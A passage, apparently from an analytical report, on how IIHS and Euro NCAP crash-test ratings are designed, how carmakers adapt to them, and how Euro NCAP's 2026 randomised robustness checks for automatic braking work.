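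Changing a car to do well in a new test can also make it worse in other ways. The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers' Butts* describes a large bracket that Jeep added behind the Wrangler's front passenger-side wheel, apparently to cope with the small overlap test on that side. The bracket hangs low enough to reduce ground clearance, which matters for off-road driving. Quick fixes like this are more likely when a new test is introduced while a model is already in production.

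Replacing a test can also leave a gap between the old test and the new one. IIHS ratings included no sled test for seats between 2022 and January 2026. Federal rules still covered the position of head restraints, but a carmaker could have made a seat's stiffness less safe without affecting any IIHS grade.

### Do the ratings encourage heavier cars?

Heavier vehicles tend to protect their own occupants at the expense of people in other cars. The economist Michelle White's *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* found that replacing cars with light trucks caused many more crashes that killed people outside the trucks. If safety ratings favoured heavier vehicles, they would make this problem worse.

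IIHS frontal ratings mostly avoid rewarding weight, because a heavy car gets no advantage from its mass against a fixed barrier. IIHS therefore tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only among vehicles of similar weight. In Duong and Scott's data, models without an award were on average about 300 pounds (140 kg) heavier than the winners.

A rating that ignores weight gives buyers an incomplete picture of their own risk. Duong and Scott asked what would happen if it included weight. They adjusted each car's award status roughly as follows:

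adjusted award = award + (γ/δ) × (w − w̄)

Here *w* is the car's weight and *w̄* is the average weight of cars on the road, both in thousands of pounds. An extra 1,000 pounds reduces the risk of death by an estimated 0.034 percentage points (*γ*), and an award reduces it by an estimated 0.18 (*δ*). A car 1,000 pounds heavier than average would therefore gain the equivalent of about a fifth of an award.

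Buyers would then want heavier cars as the average weight rose, but the effect would be small. In a more detailed version of the model, a 100-pound increase in the average led buyers to choose cars 7 pounds heavier. Even if the whole fleet repeated this response indefinitely, the total increase would be less than 108 pounds. Duong and Scott still estimate the immediate cost of the extra deaths at up to $215 million.

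The reported reduction of 0.18 percentage points in the risk of death from an award can't be right, because the risk in the sample was only 0.11%. If an award halves the risk, a reduction of 0.055 points, the bonus for 1,000 pounds would be about three-fifths of an award instead of a fifth. The true response to weight-based ratings could therefore be larger than 7 pounds, which strengthens the case for leaving weight out.

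A bonus for every extra pound would also mislead buyers of the heaviest vehicles. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2025) reports an IIHS analysis that found weight above about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg) adds little protection for a vehicle's own occupants. The average American car already weighs 4,100 pounds.

Duong and Scott studied what people buy, so their work doesn't cover the weight that carmakers add to pass the tests, as Porsche did with the Cayenne. Ratings that give no credit for weight can still make cars heavier if adding steel is the easiest way to earn a good grade.

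## Euro NCAP's published roadmaps and three-year cycle

Euro NCAP now changes many of its tests on the same date, while IIHS usually changes its tests one at a time. Euro NCAP also publishes its plan, called a roadmap, years ahead. In *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2025), Michiel van Ratingen, the organisation's secretary general, lists roadmaps from 2010, 2014, 2017 and 2022.

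### How firm the dates are

Euro NCAP published its 2025 roadmap in September 2017, after meeting companies in the industry to discuss its first ideas. The roadmap gave a starting year for each change. Later documents, including *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* (Ellway, Sandner and colleagues), show which dates it kept:

| Change | Planned start | Actual start |
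|---|---|---|
| Frontal crash with a moving, crushable barrier | 2020 | 2020 |
| Protection for the person on the far side of the car in a side impact | 2020 | 2020 |
| Driver monitoring | 2020 | 2020 for simple systems, 2023 for more advanced ones |
| Detection of a child left in a parked car | 2022 | 2023 |
| More realistic leg test for pedestrian protection | 2022 | 2023 |
| Communication between cars, and between cars and the road | 2024 | Points for some hazard warnings; wider use planned for 2029 |

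Euro NCAP introduced the big crash tests on time, but several later items were delayed by a year or more. Communication between cars was delayed the longest, and the roadmap had already warned that the industry hadn't agreed on a technical standard for it.

The next roadmap, Vision 2030, came out in November 2022. Euro NCAP (2022) announced that from 2026 it would update its protocols every three years, with the following two updates due in 2029 and 2032. It had previously raised its requirements about every two years, according to Thatcham Research's *Hero to Zero* (2021). The longer cycle gives Euro NCAP more time to develop tests and carmakers more time to adapt.

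For the 2026 update, Euro NCAP's Rating Group worked out the scoring between mid-2022 and late 2023, and the board approved it that December. Euro NCAP (2023) then set out the points for each group of tests and the scores a car would need for each star. Those numbers didn't change afterwards. Version 10.0 of Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2025) is dated June 2025, and the new rules took effect in January 2026. Carmakers therefore had more than three years' notice of the general direction and two years' notice of the scoring, but only about six months with the overall protocol itself. Euro NCAP issued revised versions of this protocol and of its *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) in July 2026, after the rules had taken effect.

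### Who writes the tests

The members' representatives in the Rating Group came from governments, motoring clubs, test laboratories and consumer organisations, and the chairman came from Germany's federal highway research institute. The technical working groups below it also include people from industry. Ellway and colleagues wrote their paper on behalf of the crash protection groups. One of the seven authors works for Volvo Cars and another for Joyson Safety Systems, which supplies seat belts and airbags.

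These people know what can be built and have crash data that nobody else has, but they also have an interest in the result. In Vision 2030, Euro NCAP acknowledges that it had to postpone several items during negotiations over its 2023 update, and that it sometimes softened requirements to ease the introduction of a new technology. It still expected the 2023 requirements to be too hard for some manufacturers. An outsider can't easily tell which of these concessions were technically necessary.

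Euro NCAP also adjusts its requirements to keep five stars "within reach". By van Ratingen's count, three out of four cars rated in the last six years earned five stars. The star rating is therefore approaching saturation, although the underlying scores still differ.

### Stars depend on the weakest stage

The 2026 scheme follows the sequence of a crash, an idea from William Haddon, who applied the methods of epidemiology to injuries. A car can score up to 100 points in each of four stages. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), the score needed for five stars rises in two of them:

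| Stage | What earns the points | Five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Driver assistance 40, keeping the driver engaged 30, monitoring occupants 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | Frontal collisions 60, leaving the lane 20, low-speed collisions 20 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | Frontal impact 40, side impact 35, pedestrians and cyclists 20, rear impact 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
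| Post-Crash Safety | Rescue information 40, getting people out 35, emergency calls and braking after a crash 25 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Each star below five requires ten points fewer. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the stars that a car's score in each stage would earn, its overall rating is

stars = min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

A car that scores 62 in Safe Driving, 85 in Crash Avoidance, 95 in Crash Protection and 90 in Post-Crash Safety would earn five stars in 2026. Under the same tests, its Safe Driving score alone would reduce it to four stars in 2027 and three in 2028. The car's weighted average, in which Crash Protection counts for half, is nearly 86, but Euro NCAP uses that average only to choose the best cars of the year.

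A car can use up to five surplus points from one stage to fill a gap in a neighbouring one, as long as neither is Post-Crash Safety. Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so 79.879 counts as 79, and without the transferred points a car could lose a star over a tiny shortfall. Five extra points would bring the car in the example to 67 in Safe Driving, which wouldn't change its stars in any of the three years.

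Further limits, called backstops, apply however high the scores are. If a critical part of a dummy's body, such as the head or chest, scores zero in a physical crash test, the car can't get more than four stars. A car earns nothing for braking automatically for pedestrians and cyclists in the frontal tests unless its front end scores at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting people it hits. If a car offers an assisted driving system, even as an optional extra, that doesn't keep the driver sufficiently engaged, the car loses all 30 points for driver engagement. From 2028, losing those points will be enough to rule out five stars.

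This makes it hard for a carmaker to neglect a whole area. But within a stage the points add up, so a strong result in one test can make up for a weak result in another unless a backstop applies.

### How the tests get harder

In 2015 Euro NCAP introduced a test in which the full width of a car hits a rigid wall at 50 km/h. Because the law now requires a test of this kind, Euro NCAP replaced its own in 2026 with a crash into a crushable barrier at 35 km/h, which involves about half as much energy.

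In the slower crash, the dummies in the driver's seat and the back seat represent a small woman. A car gets full marks for the chest if the belt compresses it by 18 mm or less, and none at 34 mm. Euro NCAP set the 34 mm limit with older people in mind, and a 65-year-old has an estimated 50% risk of a serious injury at that compression. A belt strong enough to hold a large man in a fast crash may press too hard on a small, elderly woman in a slow one. Carmakers must also supply results from a sled test with a large male dummy at 56 km/h, so belts and airbags that adapt to the person and the crash have an advantage.

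Replacing this test was less risky than dropping one, as IIHS did with roof strength, because the law still covers the faster crash. But the legal limit for the small dummy's chest is also 34 mm, so carmakers could let a belt get considerably worse than Euro NCAP's 18 mm target and still meet the law. The remaining Euro NCAP tests at 50 and 56 km/h make this less likely.

Euro NCAP can also raise a requirement mid-cycle if it announces the increase beforehand. Inspectors score how many places a car has for child seats, how sound the anchorages are and how well various child seats fit. A car needs 7 points in 2026 and 2027 and 8 from January 2028, and any shortfall comes off its Crash Protection score. A car with 6.5 points loses half a point now and would lose one and a half in 2028. The penalty is small, but it could lower a car's score from 80 to 79.

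Euro NCAP can run a new method for several years before the results affect ratings. From 2026, carmakers must submit crash simulations with a human body model, a detailed computer model of a person, to be eligible for full marks in part of the frontal assessment. Euro NCAP collects the results but does not plan to score them until 2029. Carmakers must first show that the model reproduces the results of earlier experiments with human cadavers. Computer models can also represent people for whom no suitable crash dummy exists, including a woman of average size, whom Euro NCAP plans to add in 2029. IIHS, by contrast, graded cars with its back-seat dummy before the scoring was ready.

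### What has to wait until 2029

The three-year cycle can keep a test in place after its weaknesses have become clear. Ellway and colleagues cite figures attributing 28% to 38% of serious injuries and deaths to side impacts, yet cars score very highly in both of Euro NCAP's full-scale side crashes. In a few cases the dummy's head still hits the pole because the curtain airbag has compressed completely. Euro NCAP last made a major change to these crashes in 2020, when it raised the barrier's speed from 50 to 60 km/h, and plans the next for 2029.

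The moving barriers in the front and side tests are also now much lighter than the average car tested. They weigh 1,400 kg, while the average car that Euro NCAP tested weighed 1,453 kg in 2012–2018 and 1,803 kg in 2019–2025. These averages are for tested models, not for the cars people buy, but the difference is large. In 2029 the barrier in the frontal test will weigh 1,550 kg. Euro NCAP kept the increase small partly because a heavier barrier would make carmakers concentrate on protecting their own cars' occupants. A lighter barrier lets Euro NCAP keep pushing them to protect people in the other car. NHTSA had the same concern when it dropped its partial-width test in 2005.

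Euro NCAP's measurements of head restraint position may have worsened women's protection from whiplash while carmakers waited for a correction. In 2022, Euro NCAP reported that critics had called the measurements counterproductive for women, and said it had to address this in the short term. A new requirement for head restraints to support shorter people came in January 2026, more than three years later.

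### Does advance notice help carmakers design to the test?

Carmakers can adapt to a test they know well, as they have with the side-impact dummy that Euro NCAP has used since 2015. If the dummy's arm lies level with its top rib, the arm can push the rib in. Ellway and colleagues report that a slight change in the arm's position can raise the compression from about 20 mm to 40 mm, and the estimated risk of injury from 0% to 50%. Carmakers have therefore found ways to lift the arm clear of the rib.

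That looks like design tuning, since it improves a reading that depends on a quirk of the dummy. Euro NCAP attributes the problem to the dummy, and now lets a carmaker ask for a different assessment of the top rib if it shows, partly with human body models, that the arm's position wouldn't put a real person at greater risk. But carmakers learned about the rib from years of using the same dummy, and they could have done so without a roadmap.

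A roadmap gives carmakers much less to work with. Vision 2030 said in 2022 that a gentler full-width crash was coming, with a new type of small female dummy in the driver's seat. When the test began in 2026, Euro NCAP used an older type, and it is now considering the new one for 2029. A carmaker that had tuned its belts to the announced dummy would have prepared for the wrong dummy, but one that had developed belts suitable for small people would have been ready for either type.

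The main argument for early notice is that cars take years to change. Most models last six or seven years before a complete replacement, according to Top Gear's *Watch the Fiat Punto score zero NCAP stars* (2017). If replacements are spread evenly over time, 43% to 50% of models will be replaced within three years, compared with 7% to 8% within six months. In both cases, fewer models could be redesigned for a new test, because engineers settle a car's structure well before it goes on sale. A surprise test can't change the cars already in showrooms, though it may be the best way to find out how safe they are, as IIHS showed in 2012.

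Often Euro NCAP wants carmakers to fit particular equipment. It aims to reward better performance before the law requires it, and normally gives points only for equipment that is standard on every version of a car. A sensor that detects children left in parked cars can save a child even if the carmaker installed it only to earn the points announced in a roadmap. Since 2025 Euro NCAP has given points only for sensors that detect a living being directly, so carmakers can't earn them with a cheaper, indirect method.

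This defence is weaker for software such as automatic braking, which may work well only in the published situations. Euro NCAP concedes that it ran its track tests under "very idealised conditions". Van Ratingen warns that complex systems and shorter development times can lead to "sub-optimization" and too little testing on real roads. Early notice of the general aim therefore seems well worthwhile, but there is much less reason to publish every speed and position. In 2026 Euro NCAP began adding variations to its standard scenarios.

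The first results under the new rules had come out by July 2026. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT both earned five stars. Two cars are a small sample, and the first cars tested may have come from the best-prepared carmakers. But the contrast with the first small overlap results, in which only two of 11 cars rated good, is what one would expect when carmakers have had three years to prepare.

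### Two cars that went from five stars to none

Frequent changes make it harder to compare ratings from different years. When Euro NCAP tests an old model again, the change in its rating has two possible causes. If R(car, rules) is the rating of a particular version of a car under a particular set of rules, then

total change = [R(old car, new rules) − R(old car, old rules)] + [R(new car, new rules) − R(old car, new rules)]

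The first bracket is the effect of tougher rules and the second is the effect of changes to the car.

Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005, when the car was new, and zero in 2017, the first zero in the programme's history. Nearly all of the drop came from changes to the rules. The Courier's *Fiat Punto becomes first car to score zero star safety rating* reports that Fiat made no major revisions to the car between the two tests.

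Even this comparison needs care, because in 2005 Euro NCAP rated different kinds of protection separately. Car Throttle's *The Fiat Punto Just Received A Zero Star Euro NCAP Crash Test Rating* notes that the five stars were for protecting adults, and that the car earned three for children. By 2017 there was a single rating, and a car needed a minimum score in every area to get even one star. According to Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017), the Punto still protected adults, children and pedestrians well enough for at least two stars. It got none because it scored no points for driver assistance and crash avoidance, where its only standard equipment was a seat belt reminder for the driver. The zero did not mean that the body had become weaker. Euro NCAP's *Panda, Wrangler off the Pace in Latest Safety Ratings* (2018) reports that the Fiat Panda, last tested in 2011, also fell to zero in 2018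 for lack of such equipment.

An old model can keep its stars when it is re-tested. In 2017 Euro NCAP also re-tested several cars with recent facelifts, which are partial updates in the middle of a model's life. Most dropped to three stars, but the Toyota Yaris kept all five.

The Renault Zoe, an electric car, fell from five stars in 2013 to zero in 2021, and both causes contributed. Renault introduced a facelifted version in 2020 with a better battery. It also replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest, according to Euro NCAP's *Renault Laguna’s Legacy Ruined as ZOE and Spring Debase Electric Car Safety* (2021). In the pole test, the driver dummy's head hit the pole. The car scored 14% for driver assistance and crash avoidance, against an average of 75% that year, according to Thatcham Research.

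The missing head airbag probably explains the blow to the head, but the 2013 and 2021 pole test results aren't directly comparable because Euro NCAP changed the test in 2015. Measuring the effect of the airbag alone would require putting the older Zoe through the 2021 tests. That car might have kept a star or two, or it might still have scored zero because it lacked modern crash avoidance equipment. Which?'s *Popular small electric car gets zero stars for poor protection in crash tests* (2021) points out that the new Zoe was still legal to sell and drive.

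### How long a rating lasts

A buyer in 2020 could have looked up the Zoe and found five stars from 2013. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which Euro NCAP issued it and the two periods after that. A car rated in January 2026 keeps its stars for almost nine years, until the end of 2034, while one rated in December 2028 keeps them for six years, until the same date.

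This gives carmakers a reason to have a car tested early. A car tested in 2026 needs only 60 points in Safe Driving for five stars, and it keeps them for up to three years longer than a car that needed 80 in 2028. The year printed on the rating partly offsets this advantage. Euro NCAP updates that year automatically only if the tests are unchanged and the car would earn the same stars under the next year's requirements, so a car that barely earned its stars in 2026 keeps the older date.

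Euro NCAP also reviews each rating every year. The carmaker has to confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would not affect its star rating and would keep its test scores close to the original ones. It should send details of a facelift about four months in advance. If it sends nothing, Euro NCAP may treat the old rating as invalid and test the car under the current rules. This should make it harder for a carmaker to remove an airbag unnoticed, although Euro NCAP still relies largely on what the company reports.

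In the third quarter of 2025, 16% of the new cars registered in the EU and the UK had an expired rating and 78% had a valid one, according to van Ratingen. Most of the rest were new models awaiting a test.

### Complaints about cost

On the day it gave the Zoe zero stars, Euro NCAP gave one star to the Spring, a new electric car from Renault's budget brand Dacia. CarSifu's *Renault Zoe goes from hero to zero in Euro NCAP rating* reports Dacia's response that the Spring exceeded European safety rules and that the company doesn't add advanced features its customers won't pay for. Renault's statement didn't mention the airbag. Auto Express' *What is Euro NCAP?* quotes a defence similar to Dacia's, that safety technology "adds cost, and there is a balance to be made".

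Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, who was also on Euro NCAP's board, replied that many cars of similar size and price had solid ratings and plenty of crash avoidance equipment. He added that the savings didn't necessarily reach customers who bought the Spring or the Zoe on finance. Neither side said how much the missing equipment would have cost, so it's hard to judge who was right. The argument about price applies better to the Spring, a cheap new car, than to the Zoe, from which Renault had removed protection that earlier buyers had.

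Euro NCAP has long let a carmaker get a second rating for a car with an optional safety pack if it commits to selling enough cars with the pack. In 2017, that meant at least 25% of the model's sales in the first three years and 55% in the next three. The Kia Stonic earned three stars as standard and five with its pack. Buyers could see from the two ratings how much safety they gave up by choosing the cheaper version.

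A carmaker can also accept a bad rating. The European Transport Safety Council therefore argues in *Euro NCAP* (2026) that ratings can't replace laws, and it wants the European Commission to use the 2026 protocols as a blueprint for its next revision of the vehicle safety rules. That would repeat what happened with the 50 km/h full-width test. Euro NCAP also has to contain its own costs, and in Vision 2030 it promised to "scrap and build" where possible, dropping old tests as it adds new ones.

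### Stars and injuries on the road

Euro NCAP (2017) estimated that it had helped save 76,000 lives in the EU, and van Ratingen put the figure at 135,000 in 2025. If the two estimates cover the same countries and use the same method, they imply that Euro NCAP helped save more than 7,000 lives a year between 2017 and 2025. About 18,900 people died on Europe's roads in 2021, so at that rate total deaths would have been over a third higher without Euro NCAP. That is a lot to credit to a rating programme when laws, roads and medical care also affect the number of deaths.

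Euro NCAP's whiplash ratings can be compared more closely with injuries. By 2017 it had checked them against real-world results, and the review suggested that it could use fewer measurements and fewer simulated crashes without making the ratings much less effective. It simplified the test in 2020. In 2022 it called its latest analyses inconclusive and said that good, up-to-date injury data were lacking.

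Seats have steadily improved in the whiplash test, but Ellway and colleagues write that real-world data still show a lack of protection for women. Since 2007, the only dummy available for these sled tests has represented an average man. Prototypes of a female version appeared in 2025, and Euro NCAP hopes to use it for front seats in 2029.

Crash records have also shaped the frontal tests. Euro NCAP chose the 35 km/h crash partly because research had found that many injuries happen at fairly low speeds, and that older people are about twice as likely to be hurt as younger ones. These findings are a good reason to expect the new test to help, but nobody will know whether it has until enough redesigned cars have been in crashes.

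The star rating is harder to check than a single IIHS grade. Five stars meant different things in 2013 and 2021, so researchers can fairly compare only cars rated under similar rules. The stars also combine protection in a crash with equipment that prevents crashes. If automatic braking prevents a crash, that crash never appears in the injury records, so studying only people in crashes leaves out the benefit. Researchers would have to count crashes per mile driven as well as injuries per crash, as Brumbelow did for headlights.

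## Random checks and varied conditions in Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

If a carmaker optimises its automatic braking for a narrow set of test conditions, the system can score highly but work much less well after a small, realistic change in those conditions. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues give this as Euro NCAP's reason for varying its crash-avoidance tests. In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, Adriano Palao, who manages the organisation's work on driver assistance, said that some makers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests", but that others prepared thoroughly for real roads.

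The standard test conditions leave carmakers plenty of room to design to the test. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires a dry track and a plain background, and the car may not drive towards the sun. Apart from objects in the scenario, almost nothing may stand within 5 metres of the car's path. Robots normally steer the car and hold its speed, so a carmaker can rehearse almost exactly the run that will be scored.

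### Cones, parked cars and a slight weave

Before changing the rules, Euro NCAP tested four vehicles on small variations of two simple scenarios, an adult running across the road from the far side and a stationary car ahead. The engineers put out traffic cones, parked a car at the kerb, laid a speed bump, dressed the pedestrian dummy in dark or high-visibility clothes, or placed a cyclist where it partly hid the pedestrian. They also angled the target car and made the test car weave by about 0.2 or 0.4 metres.

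Some vehicles that did well in the standard tests braked far less when there were cones beside the road, when the pedestrian was partly hidden, or, in a similar test with a cyclist, when there was a parked car. Changes in movement, especially to the target's speed, direction or starting point, generally worsened results more than changes in scenery.

Palao and colleagues call this work exploratory, and four vehicles are too few to show much about the whole market. The results also don't prove that makers tuned their systems to the tests. A pedestrian among cones may be harder for a camera to pick out, and Euro NCAP did not compare these systems with ones that predated the tests. But the same change worsened some vehicles' performance much more than others', so at least part of the weakness came from how makers had designed their systems.

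Euro NCAP also needed to know which complications were realistic. For pedestrians, it drew on a Swedish project described by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*. The researchers, who included Toyota and Volvo employees, examined 140 crashes in which the paths of a car and a pedestrian crossed. Posts, bins, fences or similar objects were nearby in 124 of them, usually including several posts. Something blocked the view in 67 of the crashes.

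These counts show that drivers rarely meet pedestrians in surroundings as bare as a test track. They can't show that posts cause braking systems to fail, because posts stand at most pedestrian crossings. In a larger set of German crashes, pedestrians were moving at about 7 km/h on average, while the adult walking from the near side in the standard test moves at 5 km/h. The project's proposed scenarios went into the 2026 protocol, according to *Verification methods for robust driver assist system performance* from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that supported the work.

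### Predictions checked at random

Each scenario now has a grid of test conditions that combine variables such as the car's speed and the point where it would hit the target. The basic combinations form the standard range. A smaller extended range adds harder ones, such as higher speeds or a target that only a corner of the car would hit.

Testing every combination would take far too long, so Euro NCAP asks the carmaker to predict the result for each one before testing. The maker can base its predictions on simulations or simply state them. In most scenarios a prediction is one of five colours. In a 60 km/h test with a stationary motorcycle, green means no collision and red means hitting it at more than 30 km/h. Green earns full marks in the standard range, yellow 75%, orange 50%, brown 25% and red nothing.

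Euro NCAP then picks combinations at random, leaving out those the maker has marked red, and a laboratory tests them. Each scenario gets three to five of these verification tests in its standard range and two in its extended range, for a total of about 130 track runs across the frontal collision tests. A result within 2 km/h of the predicted colour counts as a match. If a result doesn't match, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

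A wrong prediction loses a carmaker more than the points for the failed test. Suppose a carmaker submits predictions without simulations, and the laboratory runs three tests. The car keeps its full predicted score if it passes all three, 67% of it if it passes two, and nothing if it passes fewer.

Now suppose the maker predicts green everywhere, but the car achieves green in only a proportion *p* of the combinations and would earn nothing in the rest. An honest prediction would earn a share *p* of the points. The exaggerated one earns, on average,

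p³ + (2/3) × 3p²(1 − p) = 2p² − p³

which is always less than *p* unless *p* is 0 or 1. For a car that achieves green in 80% of the combinations, exaggerating brings an average of 77% of the points instead of 80%, and about a one in ten chance of getting none. If the weaker combinations would have earned yellow, the maker loses more, because it gives up partial credit as well.

When a carmaker supports its predictions with simulations, the car keeps a share of its score equal to the share of tests it passes. By the same calculation, exaggerating the predictions neither gains nor loses points on average. Euro NCAP relies instead on checks of the simulation itself. If the simulation fails them, Euro NCAP treats the predictions as unsupported claims.

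Random checks let Euro NCAP cover a large grid of test conditions with few tests. A carmaker knows all the combinations in advance but not which ones the laboratory will run, so it has a reason to make the system work across the grid. The checks give it no reason to make the system work outside the grid, which is why Euro NCAP added the robustness layers.

### One layer per scenario

A robustness layer is a small, defined change to a standard scenario. Some layers change movement. For example, a pedestrian may walk faster, start closer to the road or approach at an angle. In the driver input layer, a person takes over the steering from the robot four seconds before the expected collision. The driver keeps a natural course and may look at a phone to avoid reacting to the target. Other layers affect what the sensors detect, for example through darkness, rain, low sun or objects beside the road.

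For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one of the movement layers that the maker has claimed its system can handle. The laboratory applies it to every verification test in the standard range, as long as the car does at least as well as predicted. If the car does worse in any test, it loses the points for that layer in that scenario. The laboratory then repeats that test and runs the remaining ones without the layer, so a failed layer doesn't reduce the car's score for standard conditions.

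If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of target, such as cars or pedestrians, the car loses credit for that layer in all scenarios with that target. To earn any points for layers in a scenario, a car must also get at least half of the available points in the standard range. This stops a carmaker from using robustness points to make up for a system that performs poorly in ordinary conditions.

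The random draw is good at finding a persistent weakness. Take a car whose braking always gets worse with a human driver, though its maker has claimed the driver input layer in all five car-to-car scenarios where it applies. In one of these, with a slower car ahead at a steady speed, driver input is the only movement layer, so the first failure is certain. In the other four, the chances of drawing it are 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. The probability of avoiding a second failure is

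1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/9

so the car has an 89% chance of losing the layer in all five scenarios. But all five together are worth only about 0.24 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. Euro NCAP would very probably find the weakness, and the maker would hardly notice the penalty.

### When the car in front brakes

In one common scenario, the car ahead suddenly brakes. The old version had four cases, which combined two following distances with two rates of braking. Both cars always travelled at the same set speed, and the impact point never changed. The new grid has 11 speeds, from 30 to 130 km/h, and seven impact points, which makes 77 combinations.

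In the new grid the following distance is always one second and the car ahead always slows at 4 m/s². Changes to these are now robustness layers. They matter because they affect how much time the system has. If two cars travel at speed *v* with a gap of *h* seconds, and the one in front slows at a rate *a* while the other doesn't react, they collide after about

t = √(2vh / a)

At 50 km/h, under the standard conditions, that is 2.6 seconds. It drops to 2.2 seconds if the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and to 1.9 seconds if the gap is half a second. To allow for the greater difficulty, Euro NCAP's criteria for the layer accept any result better than red in tests with harder braking or a changed gap.

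Nine layers apply to this scenario:

| Layer | What changes | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person takes over the steering and speed | Track test, if drawn |
| Braking of the car in front | 2 m/s² gentler or harder | Track test, if drawn |
| Following distance | Half a second shorter or longer | Track test, if drawn |
| Type of vehicle | A van or truck instead of a car | Maker's road data |
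| Appearance | A different colour or shape | Maker's road data |
| Weather | Rain, fog, dirt or ice | Maker's road data |
| Darkness | Almost no light | Maker's road data |
| Low sun | Glare | Maker's road data |
| Clutter | Another vehicle beside or in front of the target | Maker's road data |

The scenario is worth 2 points, with 1.6 for the standard range, 0.2 for the extended range and 0.2 for the layers. The layers count equally, so each is worth about 0.02 points. A car that brakes well only with a one-second gap and a standard rate of braking could earn 90% of the points. This is strange because the older version of the scenario always varied both the gap and the braking rate, although it covered only one speed.

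### How much a tuned car can still score

Palao and colleagues describe the points as split roughly 80/10/10 between standard range, extended range and layers. In the current protocol, the frontal collision tests match that split exactly, with 48, 6 and 6 points. The lane departure tests follow the same principle, so their 20 points divide into about 16, 2 and 2. The low-speed tests, also worth 20 points, have no layers yet.

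A car that handles the standard range perfectly but fails everything else in the first two groups would therefore get about 64 points. Five stars require 70 points for crash avoidance in 2026, so the car would need only 6 of the 20 low-speed points. The requirement rises to 80 in 2027, and the car would then need 16. A car that does well in both ranges but fails every layer could score about 92.

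Euro NCAP accepts for now that a car can earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness. Palao and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the robustness layers to count for more in later versions. Until then, the larger grids and random checks do the most to discourage carmakers from tuning cars to the tests. A braking system designed around the old scenario's single speed and impact point would match very few of the conditions in the new grid.

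### Published variations and makers' own data

Euro NCAP draws the layers at random, but it publishes them all. In March 2025, ten months before the rules took effect, its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025) set out which layers apply to each scenario. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2025) followed in October with detailed set-ups. The current version (2026) specifies poles for street lights (23 cm in diameter), traffic lights (12 cm) and signs (7 cm). In the tests with an adult from the near side, the poles stand 2.5 metres from the centre line of the car's path and 1 to 1.5 metres before the pedestrian's path. Other set-ups use a rubbish bin, two parked bicycles or a row of four bollards.

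A carmaker can build every one of these on its own track, so none is held out the way the passenger's side of the seven small SUVs was. The hope is that preparing for dozens of variations separately is harder than building a system that copes with street furniture in general. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. Euro NCAP could check by running a few unpublished variations, such as a post box or a pole in a different position, and comparing the results with those for the published ones.

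A sensor experiment gives some idea of how carmakers may respond. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues mounted a production camera and a long-range radar on a saloon car. They compared the sensors' measurements with satellite navigation positions accurate to 2 cm, first in the standard scenarios and then with the layers added. The layers hardly affected the radar. In the dark, the camera detected targets much less reliably and measured their distance and speed less accurately. It also performed somewhat worse when the target car was turned at an angle.

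Perez and colleagues concluded that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by recalibrating the software that decides when to brake. Recalibration is a one-time development cost, whereas better sensors add to the cost of every car. Drivers benefit if the new calibration works generally, but calibration is also the easiest change to fit to the published values. An experiment with one camera and one radar can't show whether carmakers will calibrate for general performance or only for those values.

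Darkness had the largest effect in this experiment, but laboratories do not routinely check that layer. Some standard pedestrian tests take place at night. For scenarios that normally run in daylight, carmakers usually support their claims with data from their own cars on real roads. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has sections for the sensors, the method, the dataset and evidence that the system classified objects correctly. Euro NCAP can ask for a track test of darkness, headlamp glare, clutter or hidden pedestrians, but it has no such test for rain or low sun.

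Road data cover conditions that a track can't reproduce, and a maker with thousands of cars on the road may have data from far more rain than any laboratory could arrange. But the maker collects and analyses these data itself, and Palao and colleagues admit that the programme is "not fully independent" in this respect. The protocol's shares for the layers that a laboratory can draw at random add up to only about 1.7 of the 6 robustness points for frontal collisions. The other 4.3 depend mainly on makers' evidence.

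### Harder to repeat

Variation also makes results less repeatable. A person glancing at a phone can't repeat a path as exactly as a robot can, so in some of the driver input tests Euro NCAP lets the impact point shift by up to 20% of the car's width. Two cars can also get different layers in the same scenario, and one car's may be easier.

Chance currently has little effect on the score because a single layer is worth so few points. If Euro NCAP gives the layers more weight, carmakers will have a stronger reason to build robust systems, but chance will also affect the score more. Euro NCAP could reduce that effect by testing several layers per scenario, though this would take more track time. A test with a single layer is also less realistic than the crashes that Petersson and colleagues examined, which might involve several posts, a parked car and other pedestrians at once.

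The extra work is already considerable, according to AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026*. AB Dynamics sells test equipment and benefits when demand for testing grows, but Palao and colleagues also expect a heavier burden. They left out some variations they had tried because laboratories couldn't repeat them reliably or fit them in.

Makers could also pass more variations by having the car brake at the slightest sign of danger, which would annoy drivers and might cause rear-end crashes. Petersson and colleagues list false activations among the problems testers still need to consider. If a system cuts the car's speed by more than 35 km/h, its maker must submit evidence that it rarely brakes without cause. Euro NCAP may then check this with scenarios where the car should not react.

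### Varied crashes and simulated people

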